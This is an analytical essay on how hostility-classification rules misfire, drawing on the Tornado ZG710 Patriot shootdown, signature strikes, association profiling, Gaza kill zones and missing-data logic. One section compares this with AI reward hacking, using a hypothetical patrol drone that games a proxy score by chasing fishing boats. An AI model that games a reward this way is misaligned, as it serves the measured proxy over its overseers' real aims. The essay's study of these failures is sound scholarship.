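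Ignorance of fact also explains why a rule can work for months and then fail without any change in its wording. Two descriptions can pick out the same things in one setting and different things in another. For example, the navy might close the port to civilian traffic for a month, during which every fast, inbound, silent vessel is an attack craft. "Fast, inbound and silent" then describes the same boats as "attacking", so the rule makes no errors and the officer keeps it when the port reopens. Fishing boats return, and some that are fast and inbound have broken radios, so they fit the rule without attacking. The officer could not have learned this from the rule's record, because it covered only a period when no fishing boats were present.

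### Clear words and the wrong result

*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) reconstructs the dispute with the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller that made Hart's ban on vehicles famous. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. Fuller replied with the example of a military truck, in perfect working order, that patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is much less clear whether the rule should keep it out. Fuller thought nobody could answer that without considering what the rule was for.

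The fishing boat in the storm is the kind of case Fuller described. It is heading straight for the harbour mouth at 24 knots with a dead radio, so it clearly meets the conditions. Giving "fast" an exact value settles whether the harbour rule applies to the boat, but not whether it should. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, finds scholars still divided over whether Hart meant "open texture" to be a feature of the language of legal rules or of law itself. The problem with the harbour rule remains even when its language is exact, so it does not depend on the answer.

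Exact language can make matters worse. Hart warned against fixing the meaning of a rule's terms once and for all, because this settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". People then have to apply the rule to cases that they would have wanted to exclude and could have excluded under looser wording. Software requires meanings to be fixed in this way. A program that compares 24 with 20 will produce the same answer every time, whereas a judge can consider whether a toy car is really a "vehicle".

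In a review of Schauer's book on rules, Judith Wagner DeCew explains that he does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective. When a case fits a rule badly, the question is whether to keep the rule or revise it. People may reasonably keep the driving age at 16 even though a few responsible 15-year-olds have to wait a year. That defence is weaker for a hostility rule, because a person wrongly classified as hostile may be killed.

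Another option is to let the officer depart from the rule. Schauer contrasts people who follow a rule even where it fits badly with people who treat it as a rule of thumb and follow its purpose. He also notes that admitting a guide dog despite a ban on dogs seems to claim less authority than extending the ban to pigs. By the same reasoning, an officer who spares a boat that the rule classifies as hostile claims less power than one who fires on a boat that the rule left out. Schauer cautions that this asymmetry assumes a view about which errors are worse. In a harbour, sparing the boat could be the worse error because it may be carrying a bomb.

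### A rescue launch and a slow attacker

Suppose the returning lifeboat is a rescue launch doing 25 knots, and its crew is still too busy to answer the query. Some way behind it, an attacker approaches at 8 knots in an old trawler packed with explosives and also does not answer. The harbour rule captures the launch and misses the trawler. An obvious fix is to change the definition of "fast".

| Minimum speed for "fast" | Rescue launch, 25 knots | Attacker, 8 knots |
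|---|---|---|
| 20 knots | Hostile (wrong) | Not marked (wrong) |
| 30 knots | Not marked (right) | Not marked (wrong) |
| 5 knots | Hostile (wrong) | Hostile (right) |

Because the rescue launch is faster than the attacker, any minimum speed low enough to classify the attacker as hostile also classifies the launch as hostile. The officer needs a different kind of fact to tell them apart, such as a call from the rescue service reporting that its launch is out.

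That fact could be added to the rule as an exception, so that a vessel is classified as hostile unless it is a rescue launch. Moyes considers such "unless" clauses, including the popular idea of a weapon that switches itself off when it detects an ambulance. Like any other condition, an exception can cover more or less than was meant. It could miss an ambulance with hidden markings or protect a stolen launch. He also objects that a list of recognisable exceptions weakens the legal presumption of civilian status, because it leaves civilians to prove that status by displaying the right signs. Commanders who trust the exceptions may also use force in places where they would otherwise have held back.

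Moyes is less concerned about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when a friendly aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. The setting is controlled, and only a few kinds of protected object can appear in it. His objections are persuasive against exceptions that replace a commander's assessment, but less so against an exception that can only prevent a shot. A rescue exception still makes the launch in the harbour safer, provided the officer stays attentive.

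### The loss of Tornado ZG710

At 2:48 a.m. Kuwaiti time on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, returning from a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The fullest public official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings.

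ZG710 was the second of two Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, and it followed the published speeds and heights for the approach. On the ground, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's software classified missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. As the Tornado began its descent, at 17,938 feet, it met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. The symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly at them.

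The crew sent an IFF query and got no response. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired one missile in self-defence. In the Board's view, they complied with the rules of engagement.

The IFF check failed on both the aircraft and the battery. Groundcrew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times during the flight, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used an older, unencrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The Board concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

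Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the other Tornado had a working IFF. If the crew had known that the two aircraft were flying as a pair, it would have been more likely to override the label. The Ministry of Defence summary says that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training covered generic threats instead of Iraqi weapons or false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

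The criteria were broad by design, based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Board thought they "should have been much tauter", given the known threat from Iraq. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that "wide classification criteria" had contributed, as had rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

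The rule was meant to capture anti-radiation missiles, but it also captured a friendly aircraft that descended like one and did not answer. The rescue launch also meets every condition for a reason unrelated to an attack.

The criteria were not the only cause. The Board named eight contributory factors, including the IFF fault, the training and the planned route, and its summary does not rank them. The summary also does not publish the criteria, so outsiders can't check whether a version limited to Iraqi missiles would have excluded this descent. But unlike the IFF fault and the missing radio equipment, the criteria did not involve a malfunction. Even if everything broken had been repaired, they could still have captured another silent aircraft on a similar path.

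Air defences still shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. On 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gives no reason for the mistake, so it doesn't show whether broad criteria were responsible.

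### Are broad criteria safer?

Whoever programmed the Patriot's criteria may have had a sensible reason to make them broad. The case for breadth runs roughly like this:

1. Missing an attack costs more than raising a false alarm.
2. Broad criteria miss fewer attacks than narrow ones.
3. Nobody knows exactly what weapons the enemy has, so criteria limited to the known ones are a gamble.
4. A false alarm does little harm, because a person checks it before anyone fires.
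5. Criteria should therefore be broad.

A missed attack can be terrible. Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026) reports on a US Army investigation into a strike on Port Shuaiba on 1 March 2026, in which a jet-powered Iranian drone killed six American soldiers. Most false alarms do far less harm, but the one over Kuwait in 2003 killed two people, so deaths have to be counted on both sides of the comparison. The frequency of each error also matters, since a minor error that occurs every night can do more total harm than a serious one that occurs once in a war.

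Broad criteria miss fewer attacks among the objects that sensors detect, but loosening a rule can't help with a weapon that never becomes a track. According to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report, radar did not detect the Port Shuaiba drone and no alarm sounded. Even the broadest criteria would have had nothing to classify. The attack therefore shows how much harm a miss can do, but it doesn't support broadening the criteria. Broader criteria might even cause misses, if a crew is busy with false alarms when a real missile arrives or has already fired its interceptors at false targets.

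I think the best reason for broad criteria is uncertainty about the enemy, since Iraq might have obtained a missile that foreign intelligence had not noticed. The Board judged that the threat was known well enough to justify tighter criteria, but it was investigating a false positive after the fact. No board would investigate a missile that was never fired, even if narrow criteria would have missed it. Still, the programmers could have covered the missiles Iraq was known to have and those it might plausibly have bought, without including every model in the world. The Cove similarly concludes that criteria should match the known threat as closely as possible, with constant monitoring and revision as that threat changes.

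A person who checks the alarm needs time and information. The Patriot crew had a minute, an incomplete picture of the airspace, and training that encouraged them to trust the label. Anyone who relies on human review to justify broad criteria has to show that the reviewer can tell a Tornado from a missile in the time available.

Moyes notes that very narrow profiles risk false negatives, because the sensor data from a real target may not match closely enough. An enemy could cause such a mismatch by modifying a missile or flying it along an unusual path. Somebody must also keep the list of threats current, and a mistake in the list could kill the battery's crew, since an anti-radiation missile is aimed at their own radar.

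How broad a rule should be depends on what the label permits, and neither broad nor narrow rules are safer in general. A broad rule makes sense for drawing an officer's attention to a boat, and a narrower one for permission to fire. On the night the Tornado was lost, one classification was used for both purposes. Separate rules help less when a missile is a minute away, because there is hardly time for a second test. Armed forces can instead keep their own aircraft out of the area where the broad rule applies. The Board observed that ZG710 might have flown a different route if planners had taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

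### The same problem in AI systems

Researchers who train AI systems face a similar gap between what they specify and what they want. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that the interpretive problems of legal rules affect all rules in natural language, including those that developers now use to guide AI. Legal systems have partial remedies, such as rules about how to make rules, precedents and accepted methods of interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also draws on legal theory, because it is uncertain how a model will apply general principles. It emphasises precedent, in which earlier decisions constrain later ones. An air-defence crew cannot consult a court during an engagement, but those who later revise the criteria could treat the Tornado case as a precedent and require every new version to classify it correctly.

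Formal methods help with a different part of the problem. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes machine-checkable law as a training signal for legal AI, holds that software can verify the structure of an argument even when its terms are open to interpretation, by checking that it covers every required factor in the right order, with valid steps between them. In the same way, a program could prove that each of the harbour rule's labels follows from its conditions, including the label given to the fishing boat.

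In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by giving it a numerical reward, which often stands in for something harder to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes "reward hacking" as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to earn that reward, often by optimising the objective exactly as specified. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) credits earlier work by Skalse and colleagues with separating this behaviour from ordinary misspecification, in which the reward is simply wrong. The harbour rule is a case of ordinary misspecification rather than reward hacking, because the fishing crew is not trying to be labelled "hostile" and no part of the system is searching for boats that meet the conditions by accident.

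The definition that Skalse and colleagues proposed, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports it, makes clear that the gap can exist before anybody optimises anything. A proxy reward is "hackable" with respect to the true one if there are two policies, or ways of behaving, such that the proxy prefers the one that is truly worse. Suppose the navy scores a patrol drone by the number of tracks it finds that the harbour rule labels hostile, although what it wants is attackers. The drone could follow either of two policies:

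| Policy | Tracks labelled hostile (proxy reward) | Attackers found (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the route from the enemy coast | 3 | 2 |
| Wait near the fishing grounds as the fleet goes home | 9 | 0 |

The proxy is higher for the fishing grounds than for the enemy coast (9 to 3), but the true reward is higher for the enemy coast (2 to 0). The proxy is therefore hackable even if the drone never leaves its box.

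Training can then widen the gap. A drone that learns from this score will tend to choose the fishing grounds, and it might also learn to fly low over boats, because their crews then hurry home and produce more fast, inbound tracks. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) relates such behaviour to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Before the navy adopted the score, hostile labels included harmless boats only when those boats happened to appear, but the score now rewards the drone for finding them.

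An enemy can change its behaviour to evade a hostility rule. If attackers learn that "fast" means at least 20 knots, they can approach at 19, and the rule will then miss more of them than it did before they knew the threshold.

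## Classifying people by behaviour, association or place

Radar can measure a boat's speed even if the boat slows to 19 knots to stay under a threshold, but no sensor can measure membership of an armed group. Maya Brehm's *Targeting People* (2019), a policy note for Article 36, explains that forces may lawfully attack soldiers, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and members of a non-state armed group who have a "continuous combat function" (roughly, a lasting role in the fighting). Soldiers usually wear a uniform, but a member of a non-state group may dress like his neighbours, live at home and spend most days on work that looks like farming from the air. A civilian who plants a mine may be taking part for an hour and look ordinary for the rest of the week.

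Rules that classify people as hostile have to use proxies, mostly what a person does, whom they deal with and where they are. Brehm argues that detecting a gun would not be enough to make its holder a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. Armed forces still use such data. Israel's Lavender software, for example, reportedly rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

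### Behaviour

The best-known rules about behaviour come from American drone strikes. In a "signature strike", the attacker targets unidentified people because they show behaviour or characteristics associated with terrorist activity. A "personality strike" targets a known individual. *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), by the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, examines whether signature strikes are legal. Its abstract, which he posted on the law blog Opinio Juris as *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), cites a Reuters report on 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010. Only 8%, about 40 people, were senior or mid-level figures whose identities the United States could have known beforehand. This suggests that most of the 500 were killed in signature strikes, though it doesn't show that the other 460 were civilians.

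The UCLA International Institute (2013) reported on a lecture Heller gave about the article. For each strike, he asked whether fitting the signature was enough in law to make a person a target, and whether the attacker had enough evidence that the person fitted it. A strike is lawful under the laws of war only if both answers are yes. He then went through several of the 14 or more signatures that the United States had used.

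| Signature | Could it lawfully suffice? | Heller's qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Yes | Being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are |
| A known al-Qaeda compound | Yes | If its main use is civilian, only during military use |
| Men of military age in an area of known terrorist activity | Never | |
| "Consorting" with known militants | Never | |
| Armed men in trucks in an area that al-Qaeda controls | Never | |
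| "Facilitating" terrorist activity | It depends on the meaning | Guiding an armed group or supplying ammunition during fighting counts. Recruiting, financing, feeding or housing fighters does not |

According to the institute's report, Heller rejected three of these because they plainly fail the evidence requirement. At least two also seem to fail the legal test. Drone surveillance could show beyond doubt that a man is 30 years old and in a particular valley, but he could still be a civilian, because being that age or in that place is not a way of taking part in a war. Carrying mortar shells to a firing position, by contrast, is itself part of the fighting.

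The label "facilitating", like "hostile", doesn't record which of several findings someone made. If a database stores only the word "facilitator", its users can't tell a man who guided an armed group through the hills from a cousin who gave the group a meal.

Heller saw two obstacles to judging the evidence. There is no international standard for how certain an attacker must be, and the US government keeps both its signatures and its evidence secret. He said an agency needs to follow someone over time, using intercepted communications and human sources, to confirm that they belong to an armed group. But signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-level militants, who are unlikely to get that much attention. The most controversial strikes also took place in Pakistan's tribal areas and parts of Yemen, where the United States relied most heavily on signatures and was least able to check them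 because such sources were unlikely to exist.

All of this assumes that the laws of war apply. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law applies instead, and Heller concludes that it would prohibit most of the signature strikes that the laws of war allow.

### Association

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants. Officials defended this as "simple logic", arguing that people found in an area of known terrorist activity or with a top al-Qaeda operative "are probably up to no good".

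Rules based on association can misclassify civilians, because fighters deal with them for everyday needs such as groceries. In a hypothetical village of 600 households with 12 fighters, a grocer who sells to everybody has contact with all 12. A disciplined fighter in a cell of four, who keeps away from the other cells, has contact only with the three others in his own. A rule that flags anyone in contact with at least five fighters would flag the grocer and miss the fighter. Lowering the threshold to three would flag them both, and probably also the nurse, the man who sells phone credit and a woman with three sons in the same cell.

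A count of contacts partly measures how many people someone deals with. The rule could instead use the proportion of a person's contacts who are fighters. That would clear the grocer, since only a small share of his customers are fighters, but not the woman, who may rarely telephone anyone but her sons.

The rule gets much worse if it can use its own labels as evidence. Suppose the author writes "anyone in contact with a hostile person is hostile":

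∀x ∀y ((Hostile(y) ∧ Contact(x, y)) → Hostile(x))

On the first pass, the software starts from the 12 fighters and marks the grocer. On the second, it treats the grocer as hostile and marks all his customers. If it keeps going, it will mark everyone connected to a fighter by any chain of contacts, which in a village means everyone. To avoid this, the software must use a separate list of people whom other evidence has shown to be fighters, and count only contacts with them.

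Rules based on contacts can flag journalists, who may meet many fighters in the course of their work. In the US court case *Zaidan v. Trump*, one plaintiff, Kareem, said he had interviewed local militants while covering Syrian rebels for a news network, and had been present at four aerial attacks. The other plaintiff believed that he was on an American kill list because SKYNET, a US surveillance programme, had identified him as a potential terrorist. These are allegations, and the court's summary of them doesn't establish that a contact rule marked either man.

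Medics are harder to identify from camera images. Brehm notes that medical personnel keep their protection even if they wear the enemy's uniform, carry a light individual weapon and display no emblem. An accurate image of such a medic shows an armed, uniformed person among fighters. It can't show the assignment to medical duties that gives the medic protection.

People can also be killed for being near a suspect, even when no rule classifies them as targets. In the appeal ruling in *Jaber v. United States* (reproduced by FindLaw), the plaintiffs alleged that two men, Salem and Waleed, were collateral damage in a signature strike. A contact rule adds to that danger by making contact with a suspect a reason to attack.

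### Place

A rule about place needs very little data:

∀x (Crossed(x) → Hostile(x))

Israeli soldiers have described orders of this form in Gaza at several points since the war began in October 2023. The soldiers applied these orders themselves, but software with a map and a drone's video feed could apply the same rule.

In Haaretz's *Israel Created 'Kill Zones' in Gaza*, published about six months into the war, a reserve officer described zones around the buildings where troops had set up. The orders were to shoot to kill people who entered, "mainly adult males", even if they were unarmed. Breaking the Silence, an organisation founded by Israeli veterans that campaigns against the occupation, collected testimonies in *The Perimeter* (2025) about a strip 800 to 1,500 metres wide along Gaza's border. The Jerusalem Post quotes one captain from the collection as saying that anyone who crossed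 a line "is considered a threat". Another soldier recalled an order to kill adult men but to fire at women and children only to drive them away. The orders seem to have varied between units, according to the Guardian's *Israel military razed Gaza perimeter land to create 'kill zone', soldiers say*.

Soldiers gave Haaretz similar accounts of the Netzarim Corridor, a military zone across the middle of Gaza. *Israel media report accuses troops of indiscriminate killing of Gaza civilians*, from AFP, relays one soldier's account that a battalion commander called everyone crossing the line a terrorist, with "no exceptions, no civilians". According to Middle East Eye, another soldier said the zone extended "as far as a sniper can see".

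Crossing a line is evidence of a person's intentions only if the person knows the line is there. Breaking the Silence reports that no clear markings showed where the perimeter began. One soldier said that reservists asked whether anyone had told the Palestinians about it and got no answer. The area had contained about 35% of Gaza's farmland, so people had ordinary reasons to go there.

Three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors in Gaza City also met the condition when they entered a kill zone, and soldiers shot them. Haaretz reports that the troops had not followed procedures, which the army later tightened. The condition does not distinguish escaped hostages from fighters, because it depends only on whether a person is inside the zone.

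Such an order can also become less accurate once civilians are in the area, as the harbour rule did after the port reopened. An officer at a forward command post told Haaretz that shooting anyone who approached was workable for a month or two, while few civilians were around, but that after six months people had to come out to survive.

Since the October 2025 ceasefire, the most important boundary in Gaza has been the "yellow line" between the Israeli-controlled part and the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *'To call it a ceasefire is a joke'* (2026), an Associated Press report, is based on interviews with three reservists. One said the order was to shoot anyone who crossed. Another said his superiors had called marking the line "too much work". A conflict-monitoring organisation recorded 58 deaths near or across the line in January 2026 and 73 in April, though these figures don't show how many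 were fighters.

The army says the whole line is now clearly marked. The Times of Israel's *IDF completes Yellow Line barrier in south Gaza* reports that the army has built a ditch and an earth embankment along the southern part, which should help people see where the line is. But the line has moved several hundred metres towards the coast, so a family that stayed where it was could end up on the wrong side.

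The Israeli military disputes the soldiers' account. It told Haaretz that it "has not defined 'kill zones'" and cited the many suspects it had arrested in combat zones. It told AFP that its operations followed orders approved by the highest ranks. It responded to *The Perimeter* by saying that it acts only against military targets and warns civilians in military areas. It told the Associated Press that it does not target civilians solely for approaching the yellow line, and that its rules require warnings before force, though troops may act against an immediate threat.

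The soldiers are mostly anonymous and may not be typical. AFP notes that nobody could independently verify Haaretz's allegations about Netzarim, although Breaking the Silence says it verifies testimonies before publishing them. But the accounts come from several outlets and different years, and a brigade commander used the term "kill zone" in the inquiry into the hostages' deaths. Both sides could be partly right. Haaretz found no order for kill zones in the army's rule book. A senior defence official told the newspaper that the chief of staff had opposed killing everyone who entered a combat zone, but that some commanders did as they pleased. If so, the rule existed only in what local commanders told their troops, and there was no written text that anyone could have checked for faults.

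More recent reports suggest that practice near the line may have changed. In June 2026, field commanders said that troops there now had to use arrest procedures instead of lethal fire, according to *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line* (Green Shaulov, 2026). The military said that the rules had not changed. *IDF troops fire on Hamas sniper near Gaza ceasefire line* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that by August, new rules limited offensive action and required top-level approval for targeted attacks. The military said it fired on the sniper because he posed an immediate threat, which is a claim about his conduct.

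*IDF: Troops kill Palestinian terrorist who crossed Gaza's Yellow Line* (Fabian, 2026) reports an October announcement in which the army said troops had killed a "terror operative". Crossing the line is the only act the announcement attributes to him. The army may have known more, but a reader can't tell whether it identified him as an operative before he crossed or because he did.

### From a feature to a fighter

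The officials' "simple logic" can be set out as an argument:

1. Most fighters have feature F.
2. This person has F.
3. So this person is probably a fighter.

That most fighters have some feature F doesn't show that a person with F is probably a fighter. Most fighters own a telephone, but so do many civilians. The inference needs a different premise, that most people with F are fighters. Suppose a valley has 10 fighters, and 9 of them drive pick-up trucks at night. If only one other person does so, 9 of the 10 night drivers are fighters. If instead 81 farmers also drive at night to take produce to market, 9 of the 90 night drivers are fighters. Most fighters drive at night in both cases, but the chance that a given night driver is a fighter falls from 90% to 10%.

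An analyst could learn the first premise by studying captured fighters, but the missing information is about melon farmers, whom an intelligence agency has much less reason to study.

A much stronger argument for classifying people by behaviour is that analysts combine several features rather than rely on one. Suppose that an area has 125 fighters and 1,000 other people, and an analyst looks for three features: driving at night, changing SIM cards often and meeting known fighters. Each feature is found in 80% of the fighters and 20% of the others. Marking everyone who drives at night would mark 100 fighters and 200 others, so a third of the marked people would be fighters. If the features are independent within each group, meaning that having one makes a person no more or less likely to have another, the proportions multiply. All three appear in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of fighters, which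 is 64 people, and in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the others, which is 8 people. Of the 72 people with all three features, 64 are fighters, or 89%.

The combination misses 61 fighters, but weak signs can add up to strong evidence. This depends on the features being independent, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. A fuel trader may drive at night because the roads are quiet, change SIM cards because coverage is poor and meet fighters because they buy fuel, so one occupation can produce all three features. The next table keeps the rates for each feature at 80% and 20% and changes only how the features overlap.

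| How the features overlap | Fighters with all three | Others with all three | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in both groups | 64 | 8 | 89% |
| The same 100 fighters have all three; independent among the others | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| Independent among fighters; 100 traders have all three | 64 | about 101 | about 39% |
| The same people have all three in both groups | 100 | 200 | 33% |

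In the third row, the features are independent among the 900 people who aren't traders, and about one of them has all three by chance. The 100 traders are enough to lower the share from 89% to 39%. In the last row, the second and third features add no information, because everyone who has one feature has all three. An analyst who multiplied the proportions would still report 89%. Overlap can also help, as the second row shows, so it isn't an objection to combining features in general. But someone has to count how often the features occur together among people who are not fighters, because that number can't be calculated from the separate percentages.

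### The case for relying on proxies

An army that refused to act on proxies could hardly fight an opponent without uniforms. The Israeli military told Haaretz that its troops had met many fighters who moved through combat areas "dressed as civilians". If soldiers had to wait for proof of membership, a group could protect its fighters by breaking the rule that they should distinguish themselves from civilians. This is a good reason to use proxies, but it doesn't make any particular proxy reliable, because when fighters succeed in looking like civilians, the features soldiers can observe are ones that civilians share.

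The Israeli commander who spoke to the Associated Press said that Hamas often sends both militants and civilians towards the yellow line to test the army's response. If he is right, soldiers have reason to watch anyone who approaches, but someone who crosses may be a civilian.

Urgency can justify acting on weaker evidence. A soldier may have only seconds to react if someone runs at him from close by, and he could be killed if he waits to be certain. Urgency is a weaker justification for a drone strike on a person several hundred metres away. One reservist said that soldiers had to supply coordinates and get approval before such a strike, which takes time, and that some gave a location based on a hunch or on where they had last seen the person.

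The law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. Defenders can also say, sometimes truthfully, that no better evidence was available, but that doesn't strengthen the evidence soldiers had. Soldiers can often get more evidence by calling out a warning, attempting an arrest or watching for longer. An officer told Haaretz that his team had approval for a drone strike on a man about to enter their zone, but called it off at the last moment when they saw him walk into a street with dozens of people, a market and children on bicycles. The military's own point about arrests suggests that troops at least sometimes had an alternative to shooting.

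### Brehm's objection to profiling people

Brehm wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly because sensors can't capture legal categories that depend on context, so the weapons will hit the wrong people. She objects to clearing an area and controlling access to it as a remedy, because anyone still inside would have to prove that they are not a lawful target. Moyes makes a similar point about exceptions. The Gaza accounts describe the same reversal of the burden of proof, but with no autonomous weapon involved.

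She also argues that profiles can be discriminatory. The laws of war prohibit adverse distinctions based on sex, and a rule about "military-age males" gives civilian men less protection than civilian women. Most fighters are men, so sex is some evidence of who is a fighter, but it is weak evidence wherever most men are not fighters, and a man can do nothing to avoid fitting the profile.

Her deepest objection would apply even if the weapon never hit a civilian. She holds that a decision to kill requires a human who has reasons specific to the person targeted and can give them afterwards, whereas a profile determines who is targeted before anyone has considered the individual.

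Human review of each target, which supporters of decision-support systems can cite in their defence, addresses the problem only if the reviewer looks at something besides the features that produced the label. Brehm cites signature strikes as an example of the problem even though she grants that people intervened before every use of force in American drone strikes.

Another reply is that better technology will make fewer mistakes. Brehm calls such promises "imaginary techno-fixes" and gives Arkin's ethical governor as a prime example, arguing that interpreting law is not a computation. This seems to dismiss the reply too quickly. A system could save civilians without interpreting the law if it made fewer fatal errors than frightened soldiers with an order to shoot. Whether any system does so is an empirical question. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a more recent statement,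 says the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation". The statement is short and gives no figures, but the states that expect benefits for civilians have the burden of showing them.

Soldiers have always attacked people by category. A uniform is a profile too, and a sniper who fires at one may know nothing else about the person wearing it. Brehm responds that distinctions based on something a person can't easily change, such as sex, are much harder to justify than distinctions based on insignia. Soldiers wear a uniform partly so that others will recognise them, and they know the risk it exposes them to. A boundary that people can see and have been warned about is a little like a uniform, because they can usually choose to stay behind it, but they can't make that choice if the line exists only on a commander's map.

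## What happens when information is missing

People who cross a line may never have heard of it. Similarly, the harbour rule counts a boat as silent whenever the software has no reply on record, even if nobody sent the crew a query. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the reply is missing, which the rule's conditions don't cover.

### "Not known to be friendly"

An officer who calls a boat "not friendly" may mean that she knows it isn't, or only that she doesn't know it is. Logicians keep these apart by writing K for "the officer knows that":

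- K ¬Friendly(x): the officer knows that x is not friendly.
- ¬K Friendly(x): the officer does not know that x is friendly.

The formulas differ only in where the "not" goes, but they can describe very different numbers of boats. Suppose 40 boats are out, and the officer has identified 12 as friendly and 3 as not friendly. She has found out nothing about the other 25. Then 3 boats are known not to be friendly, while 28 are not known to be friendly. (Neither phrase means "hostile", since one of the 3 could be a neutral ferry.)

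The group of 28 shrinks as the officer identifies more friends. A rule that marks every boat not known to be friendly therefore marks the most boats when she has the least information. A rule that marks only boats she knows are not friendly starts with none and adds them as evidence comes in.

### The closed-world assumption

Much ordinary software stores only facts that somebody has established. To let it answer "no", programmers rely on the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter described in 1978. If the records don't show that something is true, the software treats it as false. Railway passengers make the same assumption when they conclude that there is no train at 10:15 because the timetable doesn't list one. They are right to, because the railway decides which trains run and lists them all.

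A related technique, negation as failure, puts the assumption to work inside a program. The program tries to prove a statement, and if every attempt fails, it treats the statement as false. Applied to the harbour rule, it goes like this:

1. The radar data show that a boat is fast and inbound.
2. The software searches its log for a reply from that boat.
3. It finds none, so it treats "answered" as false and "not answered" as true.
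4. All three conditions now hold, and the software labels the boat "hostile".

If there is a mistake, it is in the third step. A log of replies differs from a timetable because the harbour doesn't decide which crews reply, and an empty log can have several causes.

| What happened | Reply in the log? | What it suggests about the crew |
|---|---|---|
| The crew heard the query and ignored it | No | Possibly something to hide |
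| The boat's radio was dead | No | Very little |
| The harbour's transmitter failed, so no query went out | No | Nothing |
| The operator hadn't got round to calling the boat | No | Nothing |
| The crew replied, but the software attached the reply to another track | No | They cooperated |

An obvious fix is to limit the rule to boats that the operator queried and that did not reply. If 20 boats are fast and inbound, and the operator queries 14 of them and gets replies from 9, the revised rule covers 5.

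| | Marked by the original rule | Marked if "asked" is also required |
|---|---|---|
| 14 boats queried, 9 reply | 11 | 5 |
| Transmitter down all night | 20 | 0 |

When the transmitter fails, the original rule marks every fast, inbound boat, so a fault in the harbour's own equipment counts against 20 crews. The repaired rule marks no boats, so it misses any attacker among them. This is better for the fishermen, but the system still reports a result when it lacks the information to reach one.

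The better option is to let the software return a third result, "unknown". In Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, a statement made of conditions joined by "and" is false if any condition is false, true if all are true, and otherwise unknown. A slow boat then falls outside the rule even if nobody has called it. A fast, inbound boat that nobody has called is marked "unknown", and the officer can see that the next step is to call it. The drawback is a longer list of unresolved boats. On a busy night, an officer may not have time to work through it and will then apply some default of her own.

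Programmers often decide how a rule treats missing information without noticing. SQL, the most common database language, has a third value for empty fields, which is neither true nor false. If the harbour's database has a field called "answered" and nobody has filled it in for a boat, a search for boats where "answered" is false will skip that boat. If the database instead keeps replies in a separate table, a search for boats with no matching reply will find it. Both searches are reasonable translations of "has not answered", but they give the same boat opposite labels, and the officer who wrote the rule would probably never learn that there was a choice.

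### What the law does with doubt

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I sets the opposite default for people, under which a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities applies the same presumption when the doubt is about a person's conduct, such as whether a man digging by a road is planting a mine.

Article 52(3) covers only objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using one of them for military action, attackers must presume that it isn't. This presumption doesn't apply to a concrete bunker with no ordinary civilian use.

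These articles mostly concern people and objects on land, so a boat approaching a harbour falls under the law of naval warfare. The San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement published by a group of experts in 1994, exempts small coastal fishing boats and rescue craft from attack, even if they belong to the enemy's country, and includes a similar presumption for cases of doubt. But the exemption has conditions, including that the crew submits to identification when required. It therefore matters legally whether a crew heard an order to identify itself and refused, or never received the order, but the harbour rule gives both boats the same label.

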